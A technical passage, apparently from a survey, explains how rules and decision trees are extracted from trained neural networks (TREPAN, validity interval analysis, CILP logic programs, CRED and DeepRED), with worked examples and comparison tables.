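f(x) = (1/m) · Σ_j [1 / (σ√(2π))] · e^(−(x − μ_j)² / 2σ²), with σ = 1/√m.

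This model treats the features as independent. To capture some of the dependence between them, the version of TREPAN in Craven's thesis re-estimates the distributions at each node from the training examples that reach it. It uses the new estimates only if they differ significantly from those higher in the tree, according to a statistical test.

A new input must also pass every test on the path to its node. For a test on one feature, TREPAN draws from the allowed values. An M-of-N test can be met in several ways, so TREPAN picks conditions at random, favouring the likelier ones, until enough of them hold. In Craven's example, x1 is uniform between 0 and 1, x2 is true half the time, and the node requires x1 > 0.4 and at least 1 of {x1 < 0.6, x2}. Given x1 > 0.4, the two conditions in the set have probabilities of 1/3 and 1/2. TREPAN therefore enforces the first with probability 2/5 and the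 second with probability 3/5, and draws the rest freely. The result only approximates the distribution under the constraints, although Craven presents it as exact. TREPAN makes x2 true in 80% of draws, but the exact figure is 75%.

TREPAN never uses the same feature in two M-of-N tests on one path. Without this restriction, finding even one valid input could require a very long search.

### One node with numbers

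The single unit and the ten examples from the introduction show what the queries add. Suppose the tree has already split on x1 and then x2. Three training examples reach the node where both are on, and the unit outputs "yes" for all three. A learner with only these examples would stop splitting and label the node "yes".

With a minimum of 1,000 examples, TREPAN draws 997 more inputs to add to the three it already has. Three examples are too few to justify a separate local model, so TREPAN draws the new inputs using the frequencies in the whole table, where x3 is on in 60% of examples and x5 in 40%.

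| x3 | x5 | Expected share of new inputs | Sum | Unit's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | 36% | 5 | yes |
| on | on | 24% | 1 | yes |
| off | off | 24% | 1 | yes |
| off | on | 16% | −3 | no |

About 160 answers are now "no". They come from the one combination that the training examples at this node lacked, and they show that the node needs another split.

To choose the test, TREPAN starts with the best single-feature test and adds one condition at a time. Each addition either leaves M unchanged or raises it by one, so "at least 2 of {a, b}" can become "at least 2 of {a, b, c}" or "at least 3 of {a, b, c}". Here the answers carry 0.63 bits of information, and testing x3 or x5 alone gains 0.25. Extending x3 to "at least 1 of {x3, NOT x5}" separates the two classes completely and gains all 0.63. With thousands of inputs, the search could keep adding conditions for tiny gains and produce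 very long tests. The thesis version therefore accepts an extension only if it divides the inputs in a significantly different way.

### Which node to expand, and when to stop

C4.5 grows a full tree and then prunes it, so the order of expansion hardly matters. Craven and Shavlik expect a complete description of a network to be too large to read. They let the user limit the number of internal nodes (those that hold a test), and TREPAN expands the most promising node first. It gives each node N the score

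f(N) = reach(N) × (1 − fidelity(N)),

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network on those inputs.

In the example, x1 is on in 70% of inputs and x2 in half of those, so the node above has a reach of 0.35. Its label "yes" is wrong for 16% of the inputs that reach it, which gives a score of 0.35 × 0.16 = 0.056. The neighbouring node, with x1 on and x2 off, has the same reach and the label "no". There the unit outputs "yes" when x3 is on and x5 is off, which happens in 36% of draws, so the score is 0.126 and TREPAN expands this node first. Once it has split both nodes, the tree matches the unit on all sixteen combinations of the relevant inputs, compared with fourteen for the tree grown from the ten examples alone.

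A node becomes a leaf when TREPAN is confident that nearly all inputs reaching it belong to one class. If every answer so far agrees, the number of answers needed is

n = z²(1 − ε) / ε,

where ε is the tolerated share of exceptions and z depends on the required confidence. For 5% exceptions and 95% confidence, z is 1.645 and n is 52. Growth also stops at the user's size limit. The thesis version sets aside a tenth of the training examples, measures the fidelity of each successive tree on them and returns the best one.

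### Results against C4.5 and ID2-of-3

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four problems: diagnosing heart disease (303 patients), recognising promoters (468 sequences, including the 106 that KBANN used), recognising DNA that codes for proteins (20,000 sequences), and predicting US Congress members' parties from their votes (435 members). The networks had at most one hidden layer, with up to 40 units. TREPAN used at least 1,000 inputs per split, and its trees had at most 15 internal nodes.

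Besides C4.5, the comparison includes Murphy and Pazzani's ID2-of-3, which learns trees with M-of-N tests directly from the data. Including ID2-of-3 helps show whether TREPAN's advantage comes from the network or from the form of the tests. All the figures come from held-out examples, unlike the fidelity figures for MofN.

| Measure | Heart disease | Promoters | Protein coding | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
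| TREPAN fidelity | 94.1% | 85.7% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| TREPAN accuracy | 81.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| Network accuracy | 84.5% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| C4.5 accuracy | 71.0% | 84.4% | 90.3% | 89.2% |
| ID2-of-3 accuracy | 74.6% | 83.5% | 90.9% | 87.8% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than both kinds of directly learned tree on every problem, and significantly so on all but promoters. The gain ranges from seven percentage points over ID2-of-3 on heart disease to half a point on protein coding. Craven says he chose problems on which networks beat tree learners, so the results do not show that extracting a tree from a network generally gives better accuracy than learning one directly.

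The promoter trees agree with the true answers more often than with the network. Because each problem has only two classes, we can also calculate from the table what share of the network's mistakes the trees repeat: about 90% on heart disease, 83% on voting, 58% on protein coding and 40% on promoters. The promoter trees don't repeat most of the network's mistakes, which limits their use for debugging it, as with MofN's rules.

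Craven and Shavlik measured a tree's readability by counting its internal nodes and the symbols in its tests. A test on one feature counts as one symbol, and an M-of-N test counts as N.

| Measure | Heart disease | Promoters | Protein coding | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes, TREPAN | 11.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| Nodes, C4.5 | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |
| Nodes, ID2-of-3 | 15.7 | 12.6 | 66.0 | 19.2 |
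| Symbols, TREPAN | 20.8 | 23.8 | 36.0 | 20.8 |
| Symbols, C4.5 | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |
| Symbols, ID2-of-3 | 48.8 | 47.5 | 455.3 | 77.3 |

TREPAN's trees always have the fewest nodes, but C4.5's trees have fewer symbols on the promoters problem and slightly fewer on two others. Even a tree with few nodes can be hard to apply in one's head or to interpret. One protein-coding tree in Craven's thesis has only two internal nodes, but the first tests whether at least 11 of 13 conditions hold, and the second whether at least 14 of 28 do.

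Craven also applied TREPAN to two networks that other researchers had built. One controlled elevators in a simulated ten-storey building. A tree with four internal nodes chose the same action as the network in 89% to 92% of situations, and most disagreements arose where the network rated stopping and continuing about equally. The other network predicted the dollar–mark exchange rate, and the tree matched its up-or-down forecasts only about 80% of the time. Trading on the tree's forecasts still earned nearly the same profit as trading on the network's. Fidelity counts all disagreements equally, but Craven attributes the similar profit to disagreements occurring on days when the network predicted almost no change.

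### Which parts of TREPAN matter

Craven removed one component of TREPAN at a time and measured fidelity on six problems: the four above, assigning stress to letters in English words, and diagnosing faults in telephone lines. For the telephone problem, TREPAN had to describe groups of twenty networks, with an average of over 10,000 weights and biases per group.

Without the drawn inputs, fidelity fell on heart disease, promoters and word stress. It hardly changed on voting or on protein coding, where training examples were already plentiful. On the telephone problem, it rose from 89% to over 95%. The features there depend on one another in known ways, but TREPAN's model leaves out most of these dependencies, so TREPAN drew misleading combinations of feature values. The same could happen in the worked example if x5 is never on while x1 and x2 are on and x3 is off. The 160 "no" answers would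 then be for inputs that never occur. TREPAN without drawn inputs resembles PedC5.0, the later standard baseline, which learns only from the network's answers to the training examples.

Drawing inputs uniformly, without a model of the data, did considerably worse on three problems, and worst on the telephone problem. The local models made almost no difference. Best-first growth did not improve fidelity over growing the tree one level at a time, although it gave the user finer control over the tree's size. M-of-N tests usually gave higher fidelity for the same number of nodes, but Craven did not hold the total number of conditions fixed.

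### What a black-box method misses

TREPAN treats the network as a black box, so it ignores any useful concepts that the hidden layers have learned. In the promoter problem, for example, MofN's rules for a KBANN network kept "minus35" and "minus10" as separate intermediate facts. A typical TREPAN tree for an ordinary promoter network first tests whether at least 4 of ten conditions hold, and those conditions mix nucleotides from both regions. Craven concedes that a method that describes individual units might find better solutions on knowledge-based networks, and he suggests combining the two approaches.

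Querying single inputs cannot prove that the network gives every input in a region the same class. Craven considered asking about all the inputs that satisfy a rule at once, but such questions are much harder to answer for a network with hidden layers. TREPAN therefore labels each leaf using a sample of inputs, and the network may classify some other inputs that reach the leaf differently.

An advantage of TREPAN is that the number of weights in the network affects the work needed to expand a tree node only through the time the network takes to compute an output. This work grows at most in proportion to m²n³v², where m is the sample size, n the number of features and v the largest number of values a discrete feature can take. A user interested in the inside of the network can also use TREPAN to describe when a particular hidden unit is active.

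Craven compared TREPAN with MofN, which reads the network's weights. The comparison used ordinary networks trained with soft weight-sharing, which should help MofN. On the promoter problem, TREPAN's fidelity was 91.7% and MofN's was 89.3%, a significant difference, and their descriptions were equally long. On the word-stress problem, fidelity was 92.1% for TREPAN and 91.5% for MofN, but TREPAN's trees contained 72 references to features on average, compared with 662 in MofN's rules. So access to the weights did not give MofN higher fidelity on either problem. The test covers only small networks and one method that reads weights, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of deep networks.

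### Later versions and recent uses

*X-TREPAN* (2015) extends the algorithm to generalised feedforward networks and looks for the settings that suit different kinds of data. In 2019 Confalonieri and colleagues presented Trepan Reloaded. According to *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020), it also uses ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the concepts in a field.

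Researchers still fit trees to networks' outputs. *Active Feature Acquisition for Cost-Efficient Temporal Prediction with Reduced Participant Burden* (2026) introduces TREACT, which takes a network that selects the next measurements to request from study participants and turns it into one shallow tree per measurement period. Experts can follow these trees by hand, audit them or amend them. *Editable XAI* (2026) also distils networks into trees, but lets users write their own tree and converts it exactly into a network, much as KBANN did with rules. Unlike TREPAN, *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) uses the network's internal structure to reconstruct a decision tree, treating each input's run through the network as a path in that tree.

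## Extraction with proofs: validity intervals and sound logic programs

Sampled queries, such as TREPAN's, cannot prove that a rule holds for every input it covers. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* provides such proofs with validity interval analysis (VIA), a method from the mid-1990s. VIA uses the network's weights, but unlike MofN it does not require units to be nearly on or off, or hidden units to have a recognisable meaning.

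### Testing a rule by assuming the opposite

VIA gives every unit an interval that must contain its activation. If nothing is known about the unit, the interval is 0 to 1. VIA then narrows the intervals one layer of weights at a time, in two phases. The forward phase computes the smallest and largest sum that each unit can receive from the units feeding it. The backward phase computes the smallest and largest activation that each feeding unit can have without pushing some unit in the next layer out of its interval.

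The squashing function is not linear, but it always increases, so VIA can turn an interval for an activation into one for the sum. For example, "activation at most 0.5" becomes "sum at most 0". All the constraints within one layer are then linear, and linear programming, a standard technique for finding the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, gives the exact bounds for that layer. VIA excludes only activations it has proved impossible, so the intervals can only shrink.

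To test a rule, VIA sets the input intervals to the rule's premise and the output interval to the opposite of its conclusion. If no set of activations satisfies all the constraints, the rule has no counterexamples, so it holds for every input that meets its premise, including untested ones.

Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden units and one output, where σ is the sigmoid function:

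h1 = σ(6·x1 − 3), h2 = σ(6·x2 − 3), y = σ(6·h1 + 6·h2 − 9).

The output counts as on when y exceeds 0.5, which happens when h1 + h2 is above 1.5. The first rule to test is IF x1 ≥ 0.8 AND x2 ≥ 0.7 THEN y. If the premise holds, h1 is at least 0.858 and h2 is at least 0.769, so y is at least 0.68. This contradicts the negated conclusion, which requires y ≤ 0.5, so the forward phase alone proves the rule.

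The backward phase matters for the bolder rule IF x1 ≥ 0.8 THEN y.

| Unit | Start | After the forward phase | After the backward phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 |
| x2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.597 |
| h1 | 0 to 1 | 0.858 to 0.953 | 0.858 to 0.953 |
| h2 | 0 to 1 | 0.047 to 0.953 | 0.047 to 0.642 |
| y | 0 to 0.5 | 0.027 to 0.5 | 0.027 to 0.5 |

For y to stay off, h1 + h2 must not exceed 1.5. Since h1 is at least 0.858, h2 is at most 0.642, and x2 is then at most 0.597. Further rounds change nothing and no interval is empty, so VIA does not confirm the rule. The rule is false, because y is off when x1 is 0.8 and x2 is 0. But the narrowing shows that every exception has x2 below 0.6, which proves a more specific rule: IF x1 ≥ 0.8 AND x2 ≥ 0.6 THEN y.

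VIA only tests rules, so the candidate rules have to come from elsewhere. Thrun describes two ways to generate them. One starts from a single example of known class and keeps widening the intervals around it for as long as VIA can confirm the resulting rule. The other starts from very general rules, such as "everything is in C", and splits each one that VIA cannot confirm into more specific rules. He also suggests taking candidates from a decision tree learned on the training data.

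### True rules that the test misses

VIA proves a rule when it finds a contradiction, but the rule may still hold when it finds none. VIA analyses each layer separately and passes only intervals from one layer to the next, so it loses any relation between hidden units that intervals cannot express.

Suppose two hidden units each compute σ(4·x1 − 4·x2) and two others each compute σ(4·x2 − 4·x1). If each unit in the first pair has activation a, each in the second has activation 1 − a, so the four activations always add up to 2. Let the output be y = σ(4 × (sum of the four activations) − 6). Then y = σ(2) ≈ 0.88 for every input, so the rule "y is always on" is true.

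VIA cannot confirm it. The forward phase gives each of the four hidden units an interval from 0.018 to 0.982. The negated conclusion requires their sum to be at most 1.5, which is possible because the intervals allow sums as low as 0.07. The backward phase cannot shrink any interval, because one unit at 0.982 and three at 0.018 still add up to less than 1.5, so VIA stops.

Merging each pair into one unit with twice the outgoing weight gives y = σ(8·p + 8·q − 6). This network computes the same function, but here VIA succeeds. For y to be off, p + q must be at most 0.75. Since each is at least 0.018, neither can exceed 0.732. Because the two units receive opposite sums, the linear program for the first layer raises both lower bounds to 0.268. Neither unit can then exceed 0.482, so both sums would have to be negative. Opposite sums can't both be negative, so VIA reaches a contradiction. Whether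 VIA can prove a true rule therefore depends on how the network computes its answer as well as on the answer itself.

In the four-unit case, VIA does confirm the rule if we divide the range of each input into quarters and check each of the sixteen resulting squares separately. But the proof then takes sixteen rules to cover the region that one true rule would cover.

Thrun recognises this excess caution. A non-linear method that considers several layers together could find more general rules, but he warns that an efficient one might also accept rules that do not hold for the network. *Neural Network Output Optimization Using Interval Analysis* (de Weerdt, Chu and Mulder, 2009) names a "dependency effect" and a high computing load as the major drawbacks of interval analysis for networks.

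### Rules for a robot arm

Thrun's main experiment used a network that predicts the position of a robot arm's tip from the angles of its five joints. The network had five hidden units and was trained on 8,192 examples. Part of the arm's range lies below the surface of the table it stands on, so some joint settings would cause a damaging collision. The rules had to separate safe settings from unsafe ones.

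Thrun repeatedly picked a random joint setting that no earlier rule covered and widened it into a rule. Starting from one safe setting, VIA removed eight of the ten bounds on the joint angles and left

IF angle 2 ≤ 90.5° AND angle 3 ≤ 27.3° THEN safe.

This rule alone covers 17.1% of all possible settings. Rules that began close to the boundary between safe and unsafe were much narrower.

| Rules extracted | Average coverage per rule | Share of all settings covered |
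|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 9.79% | 30.2% |
| First 100 | 2.59% | 47.8% |
| First 1,000 | 1.20% | 61.6% |
| First 10,000 | 0.335% | 84.4% |

Thrun also writes that it takes an average of 11 rules to cover more than half of the space, which doesn't match these figures. Even 10,000 rules leave 15.6% of the settings uncovered, although the network has only about fifty weights and biases. Thrun points out that no finite number of these rules can cover the whole space, because the boundary is curved and each rule describes a box.

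A proven rule also describes only the network. The rule above guarantees that the network predicts a safe position whenever the two angles are within the limits. If the network is wrong about the arm in that range, the rule is wrong too. Proven rules are therefore well suited to debugging because they reproduce the network's mistakes, which many of MofN's rules do not.

VIA also recovered compact versions of the correct rules on the MONKS problems. Each test needs many runs of linear programming, and Thrun warns that searching for rules without domain knowledge can take a very long time, although he reports reasonable times in his own experiments. He doubts that any method can turn every network into a compact and accurate rule set, and writes that "neural networks are their own best description". He still considers VIA promising for deep networks, because approximate methods accumulate errors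 from layer to layer. VIA avoids those errors, but it can lose more of the relations between units with each added layer. The robot-arm experiment does not test how much this matters.

### Encoding a logic program with negation

VIA proves rules one at a time and doesn't guarantee that they cover all the inputs. *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks* (Garcez, Broda and Gabbay, 2001) aims for proofs about the whole rule set. It is part of a research programme that follows the same cycle as KBANN and MofN.

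The programme's encoding is called CILP (Connectionist Inductive Learning and Logic Programming). Unlike KBANN, it needs only one hidden layer for any propositional logic program, even one whose rules depend on their own conclusions, because a loop feeds the outputs back to the inputs. *Neural-Symbolic Cognitive Reasoning* (d'Avila Garcez, Lamb and Gabbay, 2009) gives the construction and its proof.

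Each fact has an input unit, an output unit or both, and each rule has one hidden unit. Activations run from −1 to 1. A fact counts as true if its activation is above a chosen value A and as false if it is below −A. As in KBANN, plain and negated terms get links of opposite weight, here W and −W. The link from each rule's hidden unit to its conclusion also has weight W. Let m be the largest number of terms in any rule, or the largest number of rules with the same conclusion, whichever is greater. The construction then requires

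A > (m − 1) / (m + 1),

W ≥ (2/β) · [ln(1 + A) − ln(1 − A)] / [m·(A − 1) + A + 1],

where β is the steepness of the squashing function. The threshold is ½(1 + A)(k − 1)·W for a rule with k terms, and ½(1 + A)(1 − r)·W for a fact that r rules can derive.

In the lending policy from the introduction, no rule has more than two terms and no conclusion has more than two rules, so m is 2 and A must exceed 1/3. With A = 0.5 and β = 1, W must be at least 4.39; this example uses 4.5. The hidden unit for IF solvent AND NOT risky THEN approve has a threshold of 3.375. In the least favourable case where the premise holds, "solvent" is at 0.5 and "risky" at −0.5. The sum minus the threshold is 2.25 + 2.25 − 3.375 = 1.125, which gives an activation of 0.51, above the required 0.5. In the failing case closest to activating the unit, one term is fully met and the other just misses. The result is 4.5 − 2.25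 − 3.375 = −1.125, which gives an activation of −0.51, below the required −0.5. The formulas guarantee this margin for every rule, so long premises cannot cause the errors that they can cause in a KBANN network.

The loop derives conclusions in steps. For an applicant with a high income and no debts or missed payments, the first pass switches on "solvent". The second pass uses that result to switch on "approve", and the third changes nothing. If the applicant has high debts instead, the first pass switches on both "solvent" and "risky", and "approve" stays off.

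The theorem guarantees that each pass draws exactly the conclusions that the rules allow in one step, but not that repeated passes reach a stable state. *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks* (Odense, 2019) gives a counterexample with two rules, IF NOT B THEN A and IF A THEN B. Starting with both facts false, the network makes A true, then B true, then A false, then B false, and the cycle repeats.

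### Ordering the inputs

Training changes the weights, so extraction can't simply reverse the encoding. The obvious exact method queries the network on all 2ⁿ combinations of n yes/no inputs and writes one rule for each combination that switches the output on. Garcez and colleagues reduce the number of queries by using a partial ordering of the input combinations.

In the unit worked by hand in the introduction, for example, the relevant conditions are x1, x2, x3 and NOT x5, and each one that becomes true can only raise the sum. One combination is above another if it meets all the same conditions and at least one more. If a combination switches the unit on, every combination above it does too, and if it leaves the unit off, so does every combination below it.

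Seven queries then settle all sixteen combinations. In the first, the unit stays off when x2, x3 and NOT x5 hold without x1, which settles all eight combinations without x1. In the next three, it switches on when x1 holds with exactly two of the other conditions, which also settles the combination where all four hold. In the last three, it stays off when x1 holds with only one other condition, which also settles the case of x1 alone. The lowest combinations that switch the unit on give the three rules found by hand in the introduction.

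The saving depends on the function. A unit that needs at least 10 of 20 equally weighted conditions has 184,756 minimal combinations, and each would become a separate rule. Garcez and colleagues therefore add simplification rules that shrink the extracted set.

Proofs about rule extraction concern two properties, soundness and completeness. Extraction is sound if every conclusion the rules derive is also the network's answer, and complete if the rules derive every answer the network gives. With both, fidelity is 100% on all possible inputs, not just on a test set. Soundness alone guarantees much less, since a rule set that never derives anything is sound. Adding a default answer to a sound but incomplete rule set can break soundness, because the default may differ from the network's answer on inputs the rules miss.

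Garcez and colleagues prove that their method is sound and complete for "regular" networks, roughly those whose weights have signs consistent enough for the ordering to work from the inputs to the output. The simplest case is a network with only positive weights, where switching on an input can never switch off the output.

### Splitting networks that are not regular

Many trained networks lack this regularity. Suppose h1 is on when at least one of two inputs, x1 and x2, is on, h2 is on when both are, and the output y has a positive link from h1 and a negative link from h2. Then y is on when exactly one input is on. Switching on x1 turns y on if x2 is off, but turns y off if x2 is on, so no such ordering of the inputs exists.

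Each unit taken by itself is still regular, because a negative link from a condition works like a positive link from its negation. Garcez and colleagues use such regularities by applying their method to parts of the network and then combining the rules. For this example the result would be a small logic program:

- IF x1 THEN h1
- IF x2 THEN h1
- IF x1 AND x2 THEN h2
- IF h1 AND NOT h2 THEN y

Because of the negation, an incomplete set of rules for one unit can make the combined program unsound. If the rule for h2 were missing, NOT h2 would count as true even when both inputs are on, and the program would wrongly derive y.

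Hidden activations cause a second difficulty, because a unit that is "on" can have a range of values. Suppose "on" means above 0.5, and the output y needs a total of more than 1.2 from two hidden units, h1 and h2, with links of weight 1. A sound method that uses only the fact that both units are on can guarantee a total above 1, but not above 1.2, so it can't extract the rule IF h1 AND h2 THEN y. It misses this rule even if both activations are at least 0.8 whenever the units are on.

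In an earlier report on the method, *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, d'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (1998) say that they keep soundness for networks that are not regular but have to drop completeness. Mayer-Eichberger (2006) disagrees in *Extracting Propositional Logic Programs From Neural Networks*, saying that the method loses both properties on arbitrary networks. He doesn't identify a flaw in the proof, so the claim of soundness is more credible.

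Garcez and colleagues report very high fidelity in their 2001 experiments on traditional examples and real-world problems. These measurements matter mainly for irregular networks, since the theorem already implies perfect fidelity for regular ones.

### Exact rules can still be long

Mayer-Eichberger recovers completeness by restricting the network in a different way. His units output exactly 1 or −1, so calling a unit on or off fully describes its activation. He finds the smallest sets of conditions that force each unit on or off, and simplifies the rules as he combines units rather than at the end. The method is sound and complete for feedforward networks of such units, whatever the signs of their weights. But ordinary backpropagation can't train these networks, because the slope of a step function is zero wherever it is defined.

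One output of his example network is on unless its three inputs a, b and c are all equal. Querying every combination gives six rules with three terms each. Three shorter rules are equivalent:

- IF a AND NOT b THEN y
- IF b AND NOT c THEN y
- IF c AND NOT a THEN y

Swapping the negations (b AND NOT a, c AND NOT b, a AND NOT c) gives another set that is equally short and correct, so even an exact description may reflect an arbitrary choice made during extraction. Labaf, Hitzler and Evans note in *Propositional Rule Extraction from Neural Networks under Background Knowledge* that this ambiguity disappears when rules without negation suffice. Under certain weak conditions, exactly one minimal set of such rules then reproduces the network's answers.

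Odense explains why exactness alone is of limited use. Any network with finitely many possible inputs has an exact rule set, because one can list every input with its answer, but that list is a giant lookup table. Whether a much shorter exact set exists depends on the network, and a better search cannot produce one where none exists. For continuous inputs, finer divisions bring the rules as close to the network as desired but add more conditions to read, and the robot-arm rules show how quickly those conditions can multiply.

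### Later guarantees

Many newer networks use ReLU units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and 0 otherwise. This makes an exact version of Thrun's test possible. Once we fix which units are active, the network is linear from input to output, and linear programming can check all its layers together without losing relations between units. But there can be too many cases to check. Five hidden units have at most 32 patterns of activity, while a hundred can have more than 10³⁰.

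*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) uses such patterns to prove that checking a given rule against a ReLU network is co-NP-complete, so no method is likely to be fast on every network. The result covers rules about single features, rules about weighted sums of features, and M-of-N rules. Wurm also asks whether a set of rules is consistent, meaning that some network could satisfy all of them, and whether it is exhaustive, meaning that it fixes the output for every input. VIA had verified extracted rules three decades earlier, although Wurm knew of no previous attempt. The 2025 results concern the worst case and don't establish how large a network can be checked in practice.

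Other recent work obtains exact rules by choosing a network or rule language that makes them possible. *Neural logic programs and neural nets* (2024) proves that networks with yes/no activations are equivalent to logic programs built from neurons. This gives the network a precise logical meaning, but the program may be no easier to read than the network. AIhub's *TELL explaining neural networks using logic* (2025) introduces a layer modelled on AND and OR gates. The layer's rules come directly from its weights, so they match its predictions, but developers have to build the network with this layer from the start.

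## CRED and DeepRED: decision trees layer by layer

Extraction with proofs works fully only on restricted networks, and its rules can be very long. CRED (Continuous/discrete Rule Extractor via Decision tree induction), which Sato and Tsukimoto presented in 2001, instead approximates each part of a network with decision trees trained with C4.5 on recorded activations. CRED handles one hidden layer, and DeepRED extends it to any number.

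### CRED's two rounds of trees

CRED runs the training examples through the network and records the activation of every hidden unit along with the network's answer. In the first round, C4.5 learns a tree that predicts the answer from the hidden activations. In an example that Zilke and colleagues adapt from the original paper, this tree gives one rule for class 1:

IF h2 > 0.5 AND h1 ≤ 0.6 THEN class 1.

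In the second round, CRED learns a new decision tree for each term of this rule. For the term h2 > 0.5, it labels every training example by whether the activation of h2 exceeds 0.5, and C4.5 learns to predict that label from the inputs. In this example, the input i0 is a number and i1 is a, b or c. The tree gives three premises for h2 > 0.5: i0 > 0.5; i0 ≤ 0.5 and i1 = a; and i0 ≤ 0.5 and i1 = b.

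Zilke, in *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, the master's thesis on DeepRED, completes the example by assuming a single rule for the other term, IF i0 ≤ 0.4 THEN h1 ≤ 0.6. CRED now replaces each term of the class rule with the premises that imply it. With three premises for the first term and one for the second, there are three combinations. One of them requires i0 > 0.5 and i0 ≤ 0.4, which is impossible, so CRED deletes it. In the other two, i0 ≤ 0.5 is redundant next to i0 ≤ 0.4. Two rules remain:

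- IF i0 ≤ 0.4 AND i1 = a THEN class 1
- IF i0 ≤ 0.4 AND i1 = b THEN class 1

This procedure is term-wise substitution: it rewrites a rule about hidden units by replacing each term separately and multiplying out the combinations.

Unlike MofN, CRED doesn't need units that are nearly on or off. C4.5 chooses the thresholds, can use several for one unit, and leaves out units that don't help. CRED also doesn't inspect the weights. It builds every tree from the recorded examples alone, so the rules aren't guaranteed to hold for other inputs. In their slides on DeepRED, which works the same way, Zilke and colleagues call the method decompositional with respect to the units and pedagogical with respect to each unit's behaviour.

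CRED also simplifies its rules by merging similar ones (González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz, 2017, *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*). It keeps the features that two rules share, takes the looser condition on each, and drops the rest. For instance, "a ≤ 0.3 AND b > 4 AND c > 2" and "a ≤ 0.2 AND b > 3 AND d > 2" become "a ≤ 0.3 AND b > 3". The merged rule is shorter, but it covers examples that neither original covered, such as a = 0.25, b = 3.5, c = d = 0. In preliminary tests, González and colleagues found this merging too aggressive for deep networks.

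### DeepRED's pass back through the layers

DeepRED works on one class at a time and starts from the rule "IF the output unit for this class > 0.5 THEN this class". It then moves backward through the network:

1. Collect the terms in the newest rules and remove duplicates.
2. For each term, label every training example by whether the term is true for it.
3. Let C4.5 learn a tree that predicts this label from the activations one layer closer to the inputs, and turn the tree into rules.
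4. Repeat with the terms of the new rules until the rules refer only to inputs.
5. Merge the rules, starting at the output. Substitute the rules for the last hidden layer into the rules for the class, then continue one layer at a time down to the inputs.

Removing duplicate terms saves work because a term such as h3 > 0.5 may occur in many premises but needs only one tree. After each merge, DeepRED deletes premises that cannot hold and terms that another term makes redundant. According to Zilke, this reduces time and memory drastically, since any that remained would multiply again at the next layer. DeepRED also discards irrelevant hidden units by never describing a unit that no tree uses.

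The trees introduce two kinds of error. First, C4.5 stops splitting when one class is dominant enough or too few examples remain, so each tree only approximates its term, and the errors can accumulate over the layers. Second, each test compares a single feature with a fixed threshold. A single unit with weights 1 and −1 can compute whether i1 ≥ i2, but a tree has to approximate this diagonal boundary in steps. Zilke notes that in the worst case the tree needs a split for every training example.

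### XOR with four inputs

The XOR or parity function outputs "yes" when an odd number of its inputs are on. A greedy tree learner fails on even the two-input version. Of the four combinations of x1 and x2, two are "yes" and two are "no". Splitting on x1 leaves one of each on both sides, so the gain is zero, and the same is true of x2.

Zilke built a network by hand that computes each two-input XOR in two layers. One unit in the first layer is on when both inputs are on, with the sum 7·x1 + 7·x2 − 10. Another is on when both inputs are off, with the sum −7·x1 − 7·x2 + 3. The unit in the second layer is on when both first-layer units are off. C4.5 can learn each of these three functions because splitting on a single input gives a positive information gain.

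With four inputs, the first two layers compute p = x1 XOR x2 and q = x3 XOR x4, and the next two compute y = p XOR q. Zilke and colleagues write that the four training examples 0011, 1101, 1000 and 0110 can be enough. The table shows the units each example switches on, with B for "both" and N for "neither".

| Input | B12 | N12 | B34 | N34 | p | q | Bpq | Npq | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
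| 0011 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1101 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0110 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The four examples include every combination of x1 and x2, every combination of x3 and x4, and every combination of p and q. DeepRED starts at the output, where testing Bpq or Npq gains 0.31 bits and testing both separates the classes:

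IF NOT Bpq AND NOT Npq THEN y.

The trees for these two terms give four rules about p and q:

- IF NOT p THEN NOT Bpq
- IF p AND NOT q THEN NOT Bpq
- IF p THEN NOT Npq
- IF NOT p AND q THEN NOT Npq

One layer down, DeepRED finds the rule IF NOT B12 AND NOT N12 THEN p, two rules for NOT p, and a corresponding set for q. The last set of trees gives rules for the first hidden layer in terms of the inputs, such as IF x1 AND x2 THEN B12.

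Then the merging begins. Each of the two terms in the rule for y has two premises, which makes four combinations. Two of these contain both p and NOT p, so DeepRED deletes them and keeps IF p AND NOT q THEN y and IF NOT p AND q THEN y. The second merge turns these into four rules about the first hidden layer. The third produces 24 combinations, of which 16 contradict themselves. Eight rules with four terms each remain:

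- IF x1 AND NOT x2 AND NOT x3 AND NOT x4 THEN y
- IF NOT x1 AND x2 AND NOT x3 AND NOT x4 THEN y
- IF NOT x1 AND NOT x2 AND x3 AND NOT x4 THEN y
- IF NOT x1 AND NOT x2 AND NOT x3 AND x4 THEN y
- IF x1 AND x2 AND x3 AND NOT x4 THEN y
- IF x1 AND x2 AND NOT x3 AND x4 THEN y
- IF x1 AND NOT x2 AND x3 AND x4 THEN y
- IF NOT x1 AND x2 AND x3 AND x4 THEN y

They are correct for all sixteen inputs, although DeepRED saw only four.

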